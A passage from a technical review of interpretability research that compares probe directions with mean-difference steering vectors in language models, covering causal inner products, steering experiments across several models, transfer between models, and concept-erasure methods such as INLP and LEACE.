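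For instance, multiplying the second coordinate by 10 leaves v₁ at (1, 0) but changes w₁ from (1, −3) to (1, −0.3). Their cosine rises from 0.32 to 0.96, even though the probe gives the same readings and the displacement changes y by the same amount. To convert one kind of vector into the other, a researcher has to add an inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) and then allow only coordinate changes that preserve it.

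The rotations of the residual stream that leave a transformer's output unchanged also preserve the cosines between directions, so they don't affect comparisons made with those cosines. An attention head, however, uses dot products between query and key vectors to set how much information to move from each token position. Stretching all the queries in one direction and shrinking the keys to match leaves every dot product the same, but it can change the cosine between two query directions. As Yao and colleagues point out, that cosine is therefore not a property of the function that the model computes.

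### An inner product that makes them coincide

At the last layer, the network reads an activation h by taking its dot product with the output vector γ of each word in the vocabulary. The probability of the word is proportional to exp(h·γ). Park, Choe and Veitch use this formula to relate reading directions to writing directions in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2023).

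They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman". The log-odds of "queen" over "king" are h·(γ(queen) − γ(king)). If the differences for all such pairs point the same way, their common direction g reads the concept. A trained probe can differ from g because it also learns features that correlate with the concept. If French text were disproportionately about men, for example, a probe for gender could partly detect whether the text is French.

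The writing direction l comes from pairs of contexts that differ only in the probability of the concept, such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and English-versus-French are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist, but English-versus-French and English-versus-Russian are not. Park and colleagues prove that l has a positive dot product with the reading direction g of its own concept and a dot product of zero with the g of every separable concept, as in the dual basis described earlier. Adding the l for gender therefore raises the odds of "queen" over "king" without changing the odds of "roi" over "king".

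A causal inner product is an inner product aᵀMb under which the reading directions of separable concepts are perpendicular. For any such matrix M,

l = M g

up to scale, because Mg has a dot product of zero with every separable concept's reading direction. If one transforms the space so that this inner product becomes the ordinary dot product, the reading and writing directions coincide.

The proof assumes that each concept has enough others separable from it that their reading directions, together with its own, span the whole space. In a large language model, that takes thousands of concepts. Finding M also requires assuming that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, the dot products of γ with two separable concepts' writing directions are uncorrelated. For instance, knowing that a random word is French should barely help someone predict whether it refers to a woman.

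Even then, M has as many free numbers as the activation has entries, and Park and colleagues have no principle for choosing them. They set them all to 1, which gives

l = Cov(γ)⁻¹ g

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors over the vocabulary. For the concepts that make up the spanning set, other choices would change the length of l but not its direction. The formula looks like w = S⁻¹m but runs the opposite way, from the reading direction to the writing direction, and its covariance comes from word vectors rather than activations.

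Park and colleagues found that for 26 of the 27 concepts they tested in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction. Under their inner product, the directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. Adding the writing vector for gender after "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word and pushed "king" out of the top five. It changed the odds of "queen" over "king" but not the odds of "King" over "king".

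*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that such near-perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, including where it should not. If so, finding it is weak evidence that the inner product captures which concepts are separable. The steering results are more direct evidence, but also limited. At the last layer, adding l changes the log-odds between two words by l·(γ₁ − γ₀) in any context, so these results test how the output vectors are arranged rather than how the network processes a concept. The theory does not cover the middle layers, where researchers usually steer.

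A fixed matrix may not be enough even at the last layer. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, describe adding a probe vector to an activation as a "type mismatch", for the reason that Yao and colleagues give. Their alternative, dual steering, starts from the average output vector under the model's current predictions,

φ(h) = Σ P(word | h) γ(word)

It adds the probe vector to φ(h) and then looks for the activation h′ that produces the new average. They prove that if some activation with a given probe score changes the output distribution least, as measured by KL divergence from the original distribution to the new one, dual steering reaches it. For a small step of size t,

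h′ − h ≈ t Cov_h(γ)⁻¹ w

where Cov_h(γ) weights each word by its current probability. (It is the Fisher information of the previous section, for an edit at the last layer.) The 2023 formula weights all words equally. The best edit for a given probe therefore changes with the context, so no single steering vector can be right everywhere.

One example uses Google's Gemma-3-4B and a sentence that ends "what it costs US taxpayers to build and". Dual steering with a probe for third-person verb forms moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains". Ordinary steering with the same probe also moved probability to unrelated words, such as "to", along the way. The theorem assumes that the probe already captures the concept. The further guarantee that everything else stays as close as possible to the original requires the odds between the concept's two values to be the same for every word pair. For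 example, the odds of "mother" over "father" must equal the odds of "queen" over "king".

### What activation data can and cannot predict

No simple formula describes how later layers use an activation from a middle layer. Guo and colleagues prove that activations and outputs recorded on many prompts generally do not determine the effect of editing an activation.

Let F(h) be the output, let x₁ be the activation on one of the prompts, and let V be the space spanned by the differences between the prompts' activations. Pick a vector z perpendicular to V. The function

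F(h) + z·(h − x₁)

gives the same output as F on every prompt, because z·(h − x₁) is zero there. But if someone adds a vector u to the activation, the two functions respond differently, by z·u. When u has any component outside V, some choice of z makes the effect equal to any number at all.

In the two-coordinate example, suppose that n is always zero and there is no noise. A network that computes h₁ and one that computes h₁ − 3h₂ then produce identical data, but adding (0, 1) leaves the first network's output unchanged and lowers the second's by 3. We therefore can't tell from the data what effect the intervention will have. A template that holds everything but the concept fixed has the same problem, even though it brings the probe direction closer to the mean difference.

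The result is strongest when there are few prompts. Guo and colleagues analysed groups of at most eleven prompts, so V had at most ten dimensions, and more than 99.9% of a typical steering edit's length lay outside V. With enough varied prompts, V could fill the whole space and the argument would no longer apply, although two curved functions could still agree on every prompt and have different slopes. The result also doesn't restrict anyone who has the network's weights, because they can compute the gradient ∇F for each prompt with a single backward pass, and ∇F shows how the output responds to a small move in any direction.

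Guo and colleagues use the gradient to measure how far a prediction from data goes wrong. For an edit Δ(h), which may differ from prompt to prompt, the first-order effect is

α = average of Δ(h)·∇F(h)

They compare α with a probe-implied change, ρ. Their probe is a straight line that predicts the output from one SAE latent's score, the dot product of h with the latent's decoder direction. Multiplying the slope of the line by the edit's average change in score gives ρ. Exactly,

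ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The Stein residual arises because the output can curve as the activation changes. The slope of a line fitted across prompts measures how the output differs between them, whereas the effect of a small edit to one prompt's activation depends on the gradient at that point. For example, suppose the activation is a single number x, either −1 or 1, and the output is x³. The line through the two points has slope 1, but the gradient at each point is 3. The residual is zero if the output is linear in the activation or if the activations follow a normal distribution.

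An omitted-variable term appears when an edit moves different coordinates from those that moved together in the data. For example, if two coordinates are always equal and the output copies the second, a line fitted to the first has slope 1, but editing the first does nothing. This happens because a slope fitted to a score describes the effect of moving the score's whole pattern, while the edit moves only one direction. A fitted slope can also understate an edit's effect. Suppose the network in the earlier example with h₁ and h₂ computes h₁ − 3h₂. A line fitted to h₁ has a slope of only about 0.1, because most of the variation in h₁ comes from n, but adding 1 to h₁ raises the output by 1.

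The covariance between the edit and the gradient matters for ablation because ablation makes a larger edit on prompts where the latent is more active. If the output is also more sensitive on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average gradient underestimates the first-order effect. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so the covariance is zero.

The table gives the results for one case of each kind, together with the average change that the edit would really cause:

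| Activation and output | Edit | Probe-implied change | First-order effect | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x is −1 or 1, output x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two equal coordinates, output copies the second | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x is 0 or 2, output x²/4 | Set x to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

For ablation, the change implied by the probe is exactly right, and the gradient's first-order estimate is twice the true change. The gradient is exact only for very small edits, so only testing can show whether it is more accurate than the probe for edits of a realistic size.

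### The test on four models

Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE at one layer of each model. Their eleven tasks included naming capitals and occupations, giving antonyms, and adding and subtracting. They used 7,063 prompts to choose latents and 1,755 others to evaluate them. They measured output as the log-probability of the correct answer, in standard deviations within each task.

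Each comparison used only prompts with the same task, answer and length. When all the prompts of a task were pooled, differences in answer and length typically accounted for 63% to 82% of the probe's slope, so a pooled probe would mostly have measured which answer was correct.

The table covers latents that a statistical test selected because their activity was associated with the output. For ablation, it gives the share of cases in which each prediction had the right sign, excluding ablations that changed nothing.

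| Model | Latent–task pairs | Median size of first-order steering effect relative to probe slope | Gradient gets sign of ablation right | Probe gets sign of ablation right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probe typically overstated the effect of steering by a factor of 20 to 35. Curvature and omitted variables both contributed. The Stein residual was typically 58% to 92% as large as the probe's slope, and the omitted-variable term was 41% to 59% as large.

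The probe's low scores on ablation need careful interpretation, since random guessing would get about half the signs right. Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and their probe read only the last token position. It therefore predicted zero for any latent active only at earlier positions, however large the effect of ablating it. In GPT-2 and the two Gemma models, about a third of the pairs had a negligible probe prediction but a non-negligible first-order effect, mostly for this reason. Part of the gap therefore comes from using only the last position. But in Llama only 4% of pairs were of this kind, and the probe still got just 35% of the signs right, though from few pairs. When the researchers averaged scores over all positions, the probes missed far fewer of these effects but still overstated the effects overall.

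The steering experiments also varied the size of the edit. With small steps, the gradient's predictions matched the actual effects almost perfectly, as expected, because a gradient is by definition the effect of a very small step. When the edit was scaled to the latent's highest observed activation, the gradient still had the right sign for nearly all pairs and was closer than the probe for almost all of them. At five times that size, the actual effect differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half for most pairs. For edits that large, researchers have to run the edited network to find out what it does.

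## Steering with probe directions and with mean differences

In an early comparison, *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023), steering along mean differences made a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model more truthful than steering along probe directions did. The researchers trained probes on the outputs of single attention heads, chose the heads whose probes were most accurate, and added a vector to those heads' outputs while the model wrote. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, about 31% of the unsteered model's answers were both true and informative. Steering along the probe directions raised this to about 35%, and steering along the mean differences raised it to about 42%. But the mean differences also disturbed the model's predictions on ordinary text more, so part of their advantage may come from a stronger intervention.

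Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, gave a LLaMA model a list of simple factual statements labelled true or false, edited its activations on the last statement, and measured how far the edit shifted the model's predicted label. Classifiers based on the mean difference were about as accurate as logistic-regression probes, but edits along the mean difference shifted the predicted label much more than edits along the probe directions.

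### Between the probe and the mean difference

Both studies compared two fixed vectors. Sadeghi and Becker also tested vectors between the two, and matched the dose. Their vectors have the form (S + λI)⁻¹m from the previous section, rescaled to length one, so a larger λ brings the vector's direction closer to that of the mean difference m. They tested m itself and 13 values of λ from 0.001τ to 1,000τ, where τ is the average within-class variance of one activation entry.

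The experiment used instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, at a layer a little under halfway through each network. For truthfulness, the classifier's task was to distinguish true from false answers to TruthfulQA questions. The steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer minus that of the most likely false one. For sentiment, the classifier was applied to Yelp reviews, and the steering effect was the change in the log-odds of positive over negative words after "Overall, the experience was". For each model and concept, every vector had the same average KL divergence on 200 neutral sentences, set between 0.0013 and 0.0028.

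They scored each vector as a classifier by its AUROC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one. The table lists the values of λ that they could not distinguish from the best value. The last two columns give the steering effect at λ = τ as a share of the mean difference's effect. For the final column, they used the same kind of text for the classifier and the steering experiment.

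| Concept | Model | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect at λ = τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 100% | 54% |

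In all six cases, the best vector for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best vector for reading was. The best classifiers reached AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the mean difference reached 0.60 to 0.89. Gemma's mean difference was nearly useless as a classifier, with AUROCs of 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but steering along it worked.

The choice of vector mattered more for sentiment than for truthfulness. For truthfulness, no vector clearly beat the mean difference, and the largest gain was 9.6%, in Qwen. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, with 99% to 111% of its effect, and a vector between the two did better. When Sadeghi and Becker chose λ on half of the held-out reviews and tested it on the other half, the chosen vector had 27% to 56% more effect than the mean difference.

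These edits were small. In Llama, the mean difference raised the truthfulness margin by 0.33, which makes the true answer about 1.4 times as likely relative to its strongest rival. That may not change which answer the model chooses. The results held when the researchers read their curves at a quarter to four times the budget, with the best steering vector always at 3τ or above. However, people who steer chat models often use much larger edits. The probes were also computed from a formula, and trained probes may point in different directions.

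### How much the angle explains

The angle between a vector and the mean difference predicts most of these steering effects. Suppose that behaviour responds only to the part of an edit that lies along m. Then

effect of v / effect of m ≈ (aᵥ / aₘ) × cos(v, m)

where aᵥ and aₘ are the strengths at which the two vectors use up the budget. At λ = τ the cosine is only 0.25 to 0.46. The budget lets the experimenter push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard along such a vector as along m, which does not make up for the angle.

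The formula is very accurate for truthfulness in Qwen. It predicts relative effects of 0.33, 0.79 and 1.11 at τ, 10τ and 100τ, and the measured effects were 0.25, 0.80 and 1.12. It underestimates the effects for sentiment. At 100τ it predicts 1.12 in Llama and 1.19 in Qwen, but the measured effects were 1.29 and 1.51, so some direction perpendicular to m must also change sentiment in those models.

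In Gemma, the predictions for truthfulness are too low from τ to 100τ. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's mean difference that neither separates the classes nor steers. Such a component lowers the cosine between m and every useful vector. With this component, the mean difference does not accurately show how the network writes the concept, but it can still contain enough of the right direction to steer.

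### The texts behind the vectors

In the main sentiment experiment, the classifier's input was up to 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt contained the first 24 words followed by "Overall, the experience was". Sadeghi and Becker therefore computed the vectors at one kind of position and added them at another. When they computed the vectors from the steering prompts instead, the effect at λ = τ dropped to between 22% and 54% of the mean difference's effect. The advantage of an intermediate vector disappeared in Llama and Gemma, and in Qwen it shrank from 56% to 31%. So the finding that probes steer sentiment as well as mean differences do depended largely on this mismatch in positions.

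For truthfulness, matching the texts meant removing an instruction from the steering prompt and slightly changing the punctuation. This made little difference in Llama and Qwen but reversed the result in Gemma, where the vector at λ = τ now had 1.3 times the effect of the mean difference. This was mainly because the mean difference now moved the margin by 0.19 instead of 0.56. Even in Gemma, the best steering vectors were at λ = 3τ to 10τ and the best classifiers at 0.3τ to τ. In all six cases, the vectors that steered best were closer to the mean difference than those that classified best, but the mean difference did not always steer better than a probe.

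Nuisance variation would explain why the texts matter so much. A probe subtracts whatever else varies in its training texts, and full reviews vary at their last word in many ways unrelated to sentiment. Prompts that all end in the same phrase probably vary less at that point, so the probe has less to cancel. Consistent with this, Llama's best sentiment classifier moved from λ = 3τ to λ = 32τ, much nearer the mean difference. (The 22% figure for Llama therefore describes λ = τ, not the best classifier.) However, the shorter texts also contain less information about the review, and AUROCs fell by 0.014 to 0.025, so the control changed more than the nuisance variation.

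### Layers where a readable concept has little effect

Sadeghi and Becker repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, with six vectors instead of fourteen. Steering worked better with vectors nearer the mean difference in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where adding the mean difference slightly lowered the margin. In four of the other 59, the ranges of good values for reading and for steering overlapped.

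The sweep also shows that a concept can be easy to read at a layer where steering it does almost nothing. These are the figures for Llama:

| Layer (of 32) | Truthfulness: best AUROC | Truthfulness: effect of mean difference | Sentiment: best AUROC | Sentiment: effect of mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.886 | −0.016 | 0.915 | 0.071 |
| 10 | 0.946 | 0.455 | 0.971 | 0.300 |
| 14 | 0.960 | 0.333 | 0.980 | 0.849 |
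| 20 | 0.948 | 0.065 | 0.970 | 1.097 |
| 28 | 0.937 | 0.011 | 0.964 | 1.135 |

Truthfulness stays almost equally readable from layer 10 to layer 28, but the effect of steering with the mean difference falls by a factor of about 40. The likeliest explanation is that the last few layers make little use of the information about truthfulness, perhaps because earlier layers have already determined the favoured answer. A smaller steering budget can't be the cause, because the researchers set the budget separately at each layer, and the one for truthfulness at layer 28 was the largest they report for Llama. Sentiment steering also works at layer 28, so that layer isn't too late for every edit.

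If steering with the mean difference has little effect at a layer, the layer might still use another direction. At layer 20 of Qwen, the mean difference moved the truthfulness margin by 0.125 on held-out questions, while the vector at λ = 10τ moved it by 0.302. At layer 28 of Llama, none of the tested directions had much effect, and the vector that did best on one half of the questions moved the margin by only 0.053 on the other half.

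The two methods differed less clearly on a third concept. Sadeghi and Becker computed a vector for "unknown" from questions that a model failed to answer correctly in six attempts, and used it to make the models say "I don't know" more often. On questions where a model gave unstable wrong answers, the mean difference raised the rate of "I don't know" by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The probe raised it by 32, 28 and 18 points, and random vectors at the same budget raised it by 7, 9 and 1. Cross-validation had put the probe between 3τ and 32τ, so it was often already fairly close to the mean difference.

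### Carrying the vectors into another model

If probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object, they should need different treatment when moved between networks. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit two linear maps for each pair of models. The matrix M predicts model B's activations from model A's, and N predicts A's from B's. A steering vector v in A becomes Mv in B, while a probe w becomes Nᵀw, because applying the probe in B means first estimating A's activation from B's and then taking the dot product with w. Yao and colleagues draw the same distinction for changes of coordinates.

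When the researchers transferred Gemma's mean differences into the other two models as displacements, the vectors had 62% to 81% of the effect of the receiving model's own mean difference. When they wrongly applied the rule for probes, the same vectors had between −13% and 7% of that effect.

Probes seemed to transfer between models better than mean differences when each was transferred with the right rule. Across twelve combinations of model pair and concept, a transferred probe kept 81% to 91% of the receiving model's AUROC above chance, while a transferred mean difference kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect. The probe kept the larger share in eleven of the twelve. This comparison favors probes because AUROC changes little near its maximum of 1. On a scale that corrects for this, probes kept 65% to 79%, and their share was larger in nine cases. The maps between models also fitted the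 concept texts worse than neutral text, which may account for some of the lost steering effect. By criteria the researchers had fixed in advance, nine of the twelve cases were inconclusive, so the evidence that reading a concept transfers better between models than changing it is only suggestive.

The sentiment vectors transferred into Gemma had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own mean difference, even though their cosines with it were −0.17 and −0.02. This could happen if most of Gemma's mean difference has no effect on sentiment. A transferred vector could then point away from that part and still steer in the right direction, because it shares the small part that does affect sentiment.

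### Averaging several probes

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Language Models Choose Sides* that probe directions can steer well in the right circumstances. Users sometimes contradict the standing instructions that developers give a chat model in its system prompt. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system prompt in only 10% of such conflicts. The researchers looked for a direction they could use to predict, just before the model starts its reply, whether it will follow the system prompt or the user.

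At the best layer for each method, the mean difference predicted which instruction Llama would follow with 81% accuracy, logistic regression with 92% and the covariance-adjusted mean difference with 97%. The right baseline is 80%, the accuracy of a classifier given only which instructions were in conflict and how the prompt phrased them. Although the examples were split evenly between the two outcomes, this classifier did better than 50% because Llama follows some instructions more often than others. The mean difference was only one percentage point more accurate than this baseline.

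Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested steering on four conflicts, such as JSON against plain text and past against present tense. They counted only coherent replies, since one setting had appeared to double compliance while 98.3% of its output was repetition. Without steering, Llama followed the system prompt in 13.2% of coherent replies. The covariance-adjusted vector separated the two outcomes best at the layer they steered, but it raised that rate only to 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition. It is another example of a direction that classifies very well but steers badly. The result does not show that plain mean differences fail, because the researchers did not report steering with one. They call their vector a "mass-mean" direction, a name that other papers use for the plain mean difference.

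The intervention that worked used the average of four logistic-regression probe directions, one trained for each conflict, rescaled to length one. This vector raised compliance to 53.0%. At a slightly lower strength, it reached 39.5%, while the individual probes reached between 11% and 26%.

Averaging over contexts could explain this. Suppose that each of the four probes has a cosine of 0.5 with a direction shared by all the conflicts, and that the rest of each probe is specific to its conflict and perpendicular to the corresponding parts of the other probes. Averaging leaves the shared part unchanged and halves the length of the conflict-specific part. After rescaling, the average has a cosine of 0.76 with the shared direction. Averaging over many examples similarly helps a mean difference, provided that nuisance variables are balanced between the classes.

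The average could also outperform each single probe without any shared direction. Suppose the four probes are perpendicular and each affects only its own conflict, in proportion to the size of the edit along it. A single probe then has its full effect on one conflict in four, while the average, which has a cosine of 0.5 with each probe, has half the effect on all four. The average's mean effect over the test is therefore twice as large. This is close to the observed result, in which the average raised compliance by 26 points and the best single probe by about 13. Steering on some of the other 37 conflicts in the researchers' benchmark would help to decide between this explanation and a shared direction.

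### A direction for correct answers

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) changed a model's error rate by steering along a single probe direction. They trained a logistic regression probe to tell correct from incorrect answers to 200 TruthfulQA questions, then added the probe direction at every token while Qwen2-7B answered the remaining 617. The error rate was 56% without steering, 61% at the most negative strength and 52% at the most positive, a range of 9.1 percentage points before rounding. Steering along a random direction and along one perpendicular to the probe each changed the error rate by less than a point.

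This is compatible with Sadeghi and Becker's results for truthfulness, in which probes also steered, but less than the mean difference did. Cho and colleagues did not report steering with the mean difference, so their experiment shows that a probe can work but not that it works as well as the mean difference. Their setup also favoured the probe, because each question had both correct and incorrect answers, which balances the topic between the classes, and because they penalised large weights, which tends to pull a probe towards the mean difference.

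They repeated the experiment on five more models and found ranges of 2.8 to 10.0 points, but they steered with a direction from partial least squares (PLS). This method finds directions whose scores covary as strongly as possible with the labels. With two classes, the first PLS direction is the mean difference, computed after any rescaling of the activation entries. Consistent with this, a one-component PLS classifier and a mean-difference classifier have identical AUROCs in all nine models for which the paper gives both. If the steering experiments used the first component, the results from five of the six models are evidence about mean differences and not about probes.

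The smallest of these effects may be noise. With 617 questions and an error rate near 57%, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.8 points, as large as the effect in Gemma-2-2B. The perpendicular control in that model moved the error rate 4.5 points the other way. Cho and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if it shared more words with the correct references than with the incorrect ones, so a change in wording alone could count as a change in accuracy.

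### When no direction improves the answers

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tried seven ways of choosing a direction in Ouro-RLTT, a model that runs its 48 layers four times for every token. None consistently improved the model's answers. Four of the choices were a probe direction, a rescaled version of it, the gradient of a probe's score, and the mean difference between successful and unsuccessful answers. The other three were small trained networks that produced the edit. The probe direction and the mean difference had a cosine of only 0.10, so these two failures came from very different directions.

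The experiments were too small to rule out a useful effect. Most used six to twelve tasks, and the edits were weak. One trained network had raised its reward during training. In the final test, with twelve tasks and four answers to each, it got 23 of 48 answers right, compared with 22 for a random direction and 21 without steering.

The target was also harder than in the other studies. An edit can shift TruthfulQA margins just by making the model favour one ready-made answer over another, but in Kirin's tests it had to make the model solve problems it would otherwise have got wrong. A probe can predict success from features that steering can't change, such as the difficulty of the question. In a separate experiment on logic problems, a probe on the first 48 tokens of reasoning predicted success with an AUROC of 0.683. A classifier that used the model's token probabilities and simple facts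 about the question, such as the length of the proof, got 0.681. If the probe direction encodes difficulty, moving an activation along it would not shorten the proof. The probe must also detect something besides difficulty, because it ranked the correct answer higher in 74% of pairs of answers to the same question. The steering vectors came from older probes, so it is unclear how much of this applies to them.

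Kirin's best guess is that training had not connected these directions to the model's success. Kirin tried to create that connection by fine-tuning the model with a fixed direction added for correct answers and subtracted for incorrect ones. On 90 new questions, adding the direction then raised the success rate by 0.8 percentage points. In a copy fine-tuned with the signs shuffled, adding it lowered the rate by 1.1 points. The 95% interval for the difference between these two effects runs from −4.4 to 8.1 points, which does not rule out a useful gain.

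## Whether removing one method's direction removes another's

Steering tests whether pushing activations along a direction is enough to change a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on the activations' component along that direction. Steering can change the behaviour even when ablation does not, because a network may respond to a vector that it never uses on ordinary inputs, or may have a substitute for one that it does use.

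Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, found that inserting a signal had a larger effect than removing it in one model and a smaller effect in another. They computed mean differences in activations between questions about entities, such as films and cities, that a model knew and questions about entities it did not know. Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer 45 percentage points more often when the entity was unknown. Replacing a known entity's component along the mean difference with that of a matched unknown entity reproduced 89% of this gap, but the reverse replacement removed only 7% of it. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 27% and 61%. If behaviour depended linearly on the component, the two replacements would have equal effects. Llama's results would be expected if any one of several signals can make the model decline, and Gemma's if several signals have to be present together.

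Some directions affect a model's behavior both when added and when ablated. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a direction that derails a model's replies when added. Ablating it cut the number of derailed replies from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the experiment and from 23 to 5 in the other. Ablating a random direction left 19 and 23 derailed replies, respectively.

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) reports the opposite result for a probe direction for preferences in Gemma-3-27B. Ablating this direction left 98–99% of the model's choices unchanged, even at the layer where steering worked best, while ablating random directions left 75–96% unchanged. This may be because probes favour directions in which activations vary little, so removing one can change the activations less than removing a random direction.

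### Why a new probe still finds the concept

Removing the component along a unit vector v changes the gap between the class means from m to

m − (v·m) v

Ablating v closes the gap between the class means only if v is parallel to the mean difference. If the cosine between them is c, a fraction √(1 − c²) of the gap remains. For the probes that Sadeghi and Becker computed at λ = τ, the cosine was 0.25 to 0.46, so ablating one of those directions would leave 89% to 97% of the gap for a new probe to use. Ablating the mean difference closes the gap completely, so the old probe's average score becomes the same for both classes.

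*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) measured this in small networks trained to track the state of a sequence, such as how deeply its brackets are nested. After Jiang removed the original probe's direction from one transformer, a refitted probe still had perfect accuracy, but the network lost nearly a third of its accuracy on the task.

Jiang explains the result with an activation that stores a value y twice, like x in the three-unit network. Deleting the copy that the probe reads breaks a network that uses that copy but not one that uses the other, even though y is still available in both cases. A large drop in performance therefore suggests that the network relied on the deleted direction, but not that it needed all the information about y. If performance does not drop, the network may still need y and be using the other copy.

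### Removing directions until no probe works

One response is to keep removing directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative null-space projection (INLP), which works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe for the concept.
2. Project every activation onto the probe's null space, the set of directions that the probe ignores.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations and remove its directions too.
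4. Stop when no new probe beats guessing the most common class.

"Null It Out" repeatedly trains a linear classifier to predict a concept and removes the direction the classifier uses. On vectors for the words most strongly associated with men or women, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. Ten rounds reduced it to 54.4%, whereas removing ten hand-picked directions, such as "she" minus "he", left it at 80.7%. The hand-picked directions therefore missed much of the gender information that a trained classifier could find.

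Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT needs when it predicts words. They checked that a probe could read a property from the last layer, then removed that property with INLP and had BERT predict words from the edited activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They also gave the property's correct labels back to the network and retrained its output step, to see whether the missing property explained any drop in prediction accuracy.

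The table gives results for text in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. Its accuracy before any edit was 94%.

| Property removed | Directions removed, of 768 | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92% | 62% | 90% |
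| Type of named entity | 133 | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of phrase | 36 | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| End of phrase | 22 | 83% | 94% | 94% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries accurately, but removing the directions they used did not harm word prediction. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from removal, though six is too few to rule one out. The result for grammatical relations is weak evidence, because removing almost any 738 of 768 directions would ruin the activation. Restoring the labels after that removal raised word accuracy only to 74%, so the edit had removed other information too.

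Using INLP also changed Jiang's conclusions. On two tasks, tracking whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones and composing permutations, the networks had lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy when a single probe direction was deleted. INLP removed up to 100 of 128 directions, and the networks lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and architecture. They lost at most 4% when random subspaces of the same size were removed. In the tenth combination, one network still solved the odd-or-even task after linear probes could no longer decode its layer.

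### An eraser that uses both directions

One projection can be enough to remove a two-valued concept. Haghighatkhah and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, found that a single projection along the mean difference removed gender information from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that all classes have the same mean if and only if no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than the best constant guess. The theorem covers every convex loss, including the one used to train logistic regression. A linear probe's average score on a class equals its score at the class mean, and with a convex loss, the average loss on a class is never lower than the loss at the average score. So if the means are equal, no probe can do better than giving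 every input the same score. If the means differ, adding a small weight along the difference between them lowers the logistic loss below that of the best constant guess.

Many edits make the means coincide. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the activations least in mean squared distance. For a binary concept, the general formula reduces to

h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·m)] m, with w = Σ⁻¹m

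where μ is the overall mean and Σ is the covariance of all the activations. The vector w is the covariance-adjusted probe direction. LEACE therefore has the same form as the earlier edit that reads with one vector and writes with another: it measures the concept with the probe and subtracts it along the mean difference.

In the earlier example with h = (y + 3n, n), LEACE leaves (3n, n), while ablating the mean difference leaves (0, n). Both edits remove y, but the ablation also removes the nuisance term 3n from the first coordinate, so its mean squared change is about ten times as large as LEACE's.

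*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with these erasers. Mean projection extends mean-difference removal to several classes. Each cell gives word accuracy after removing the property, then after removing the same number of random directions.

| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
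|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% / 4.7% | 79.5% / 94.0% | 86.8% / 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% / 4.9% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 71.0% / 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% / 90.2% | 86.9% / 94.1% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

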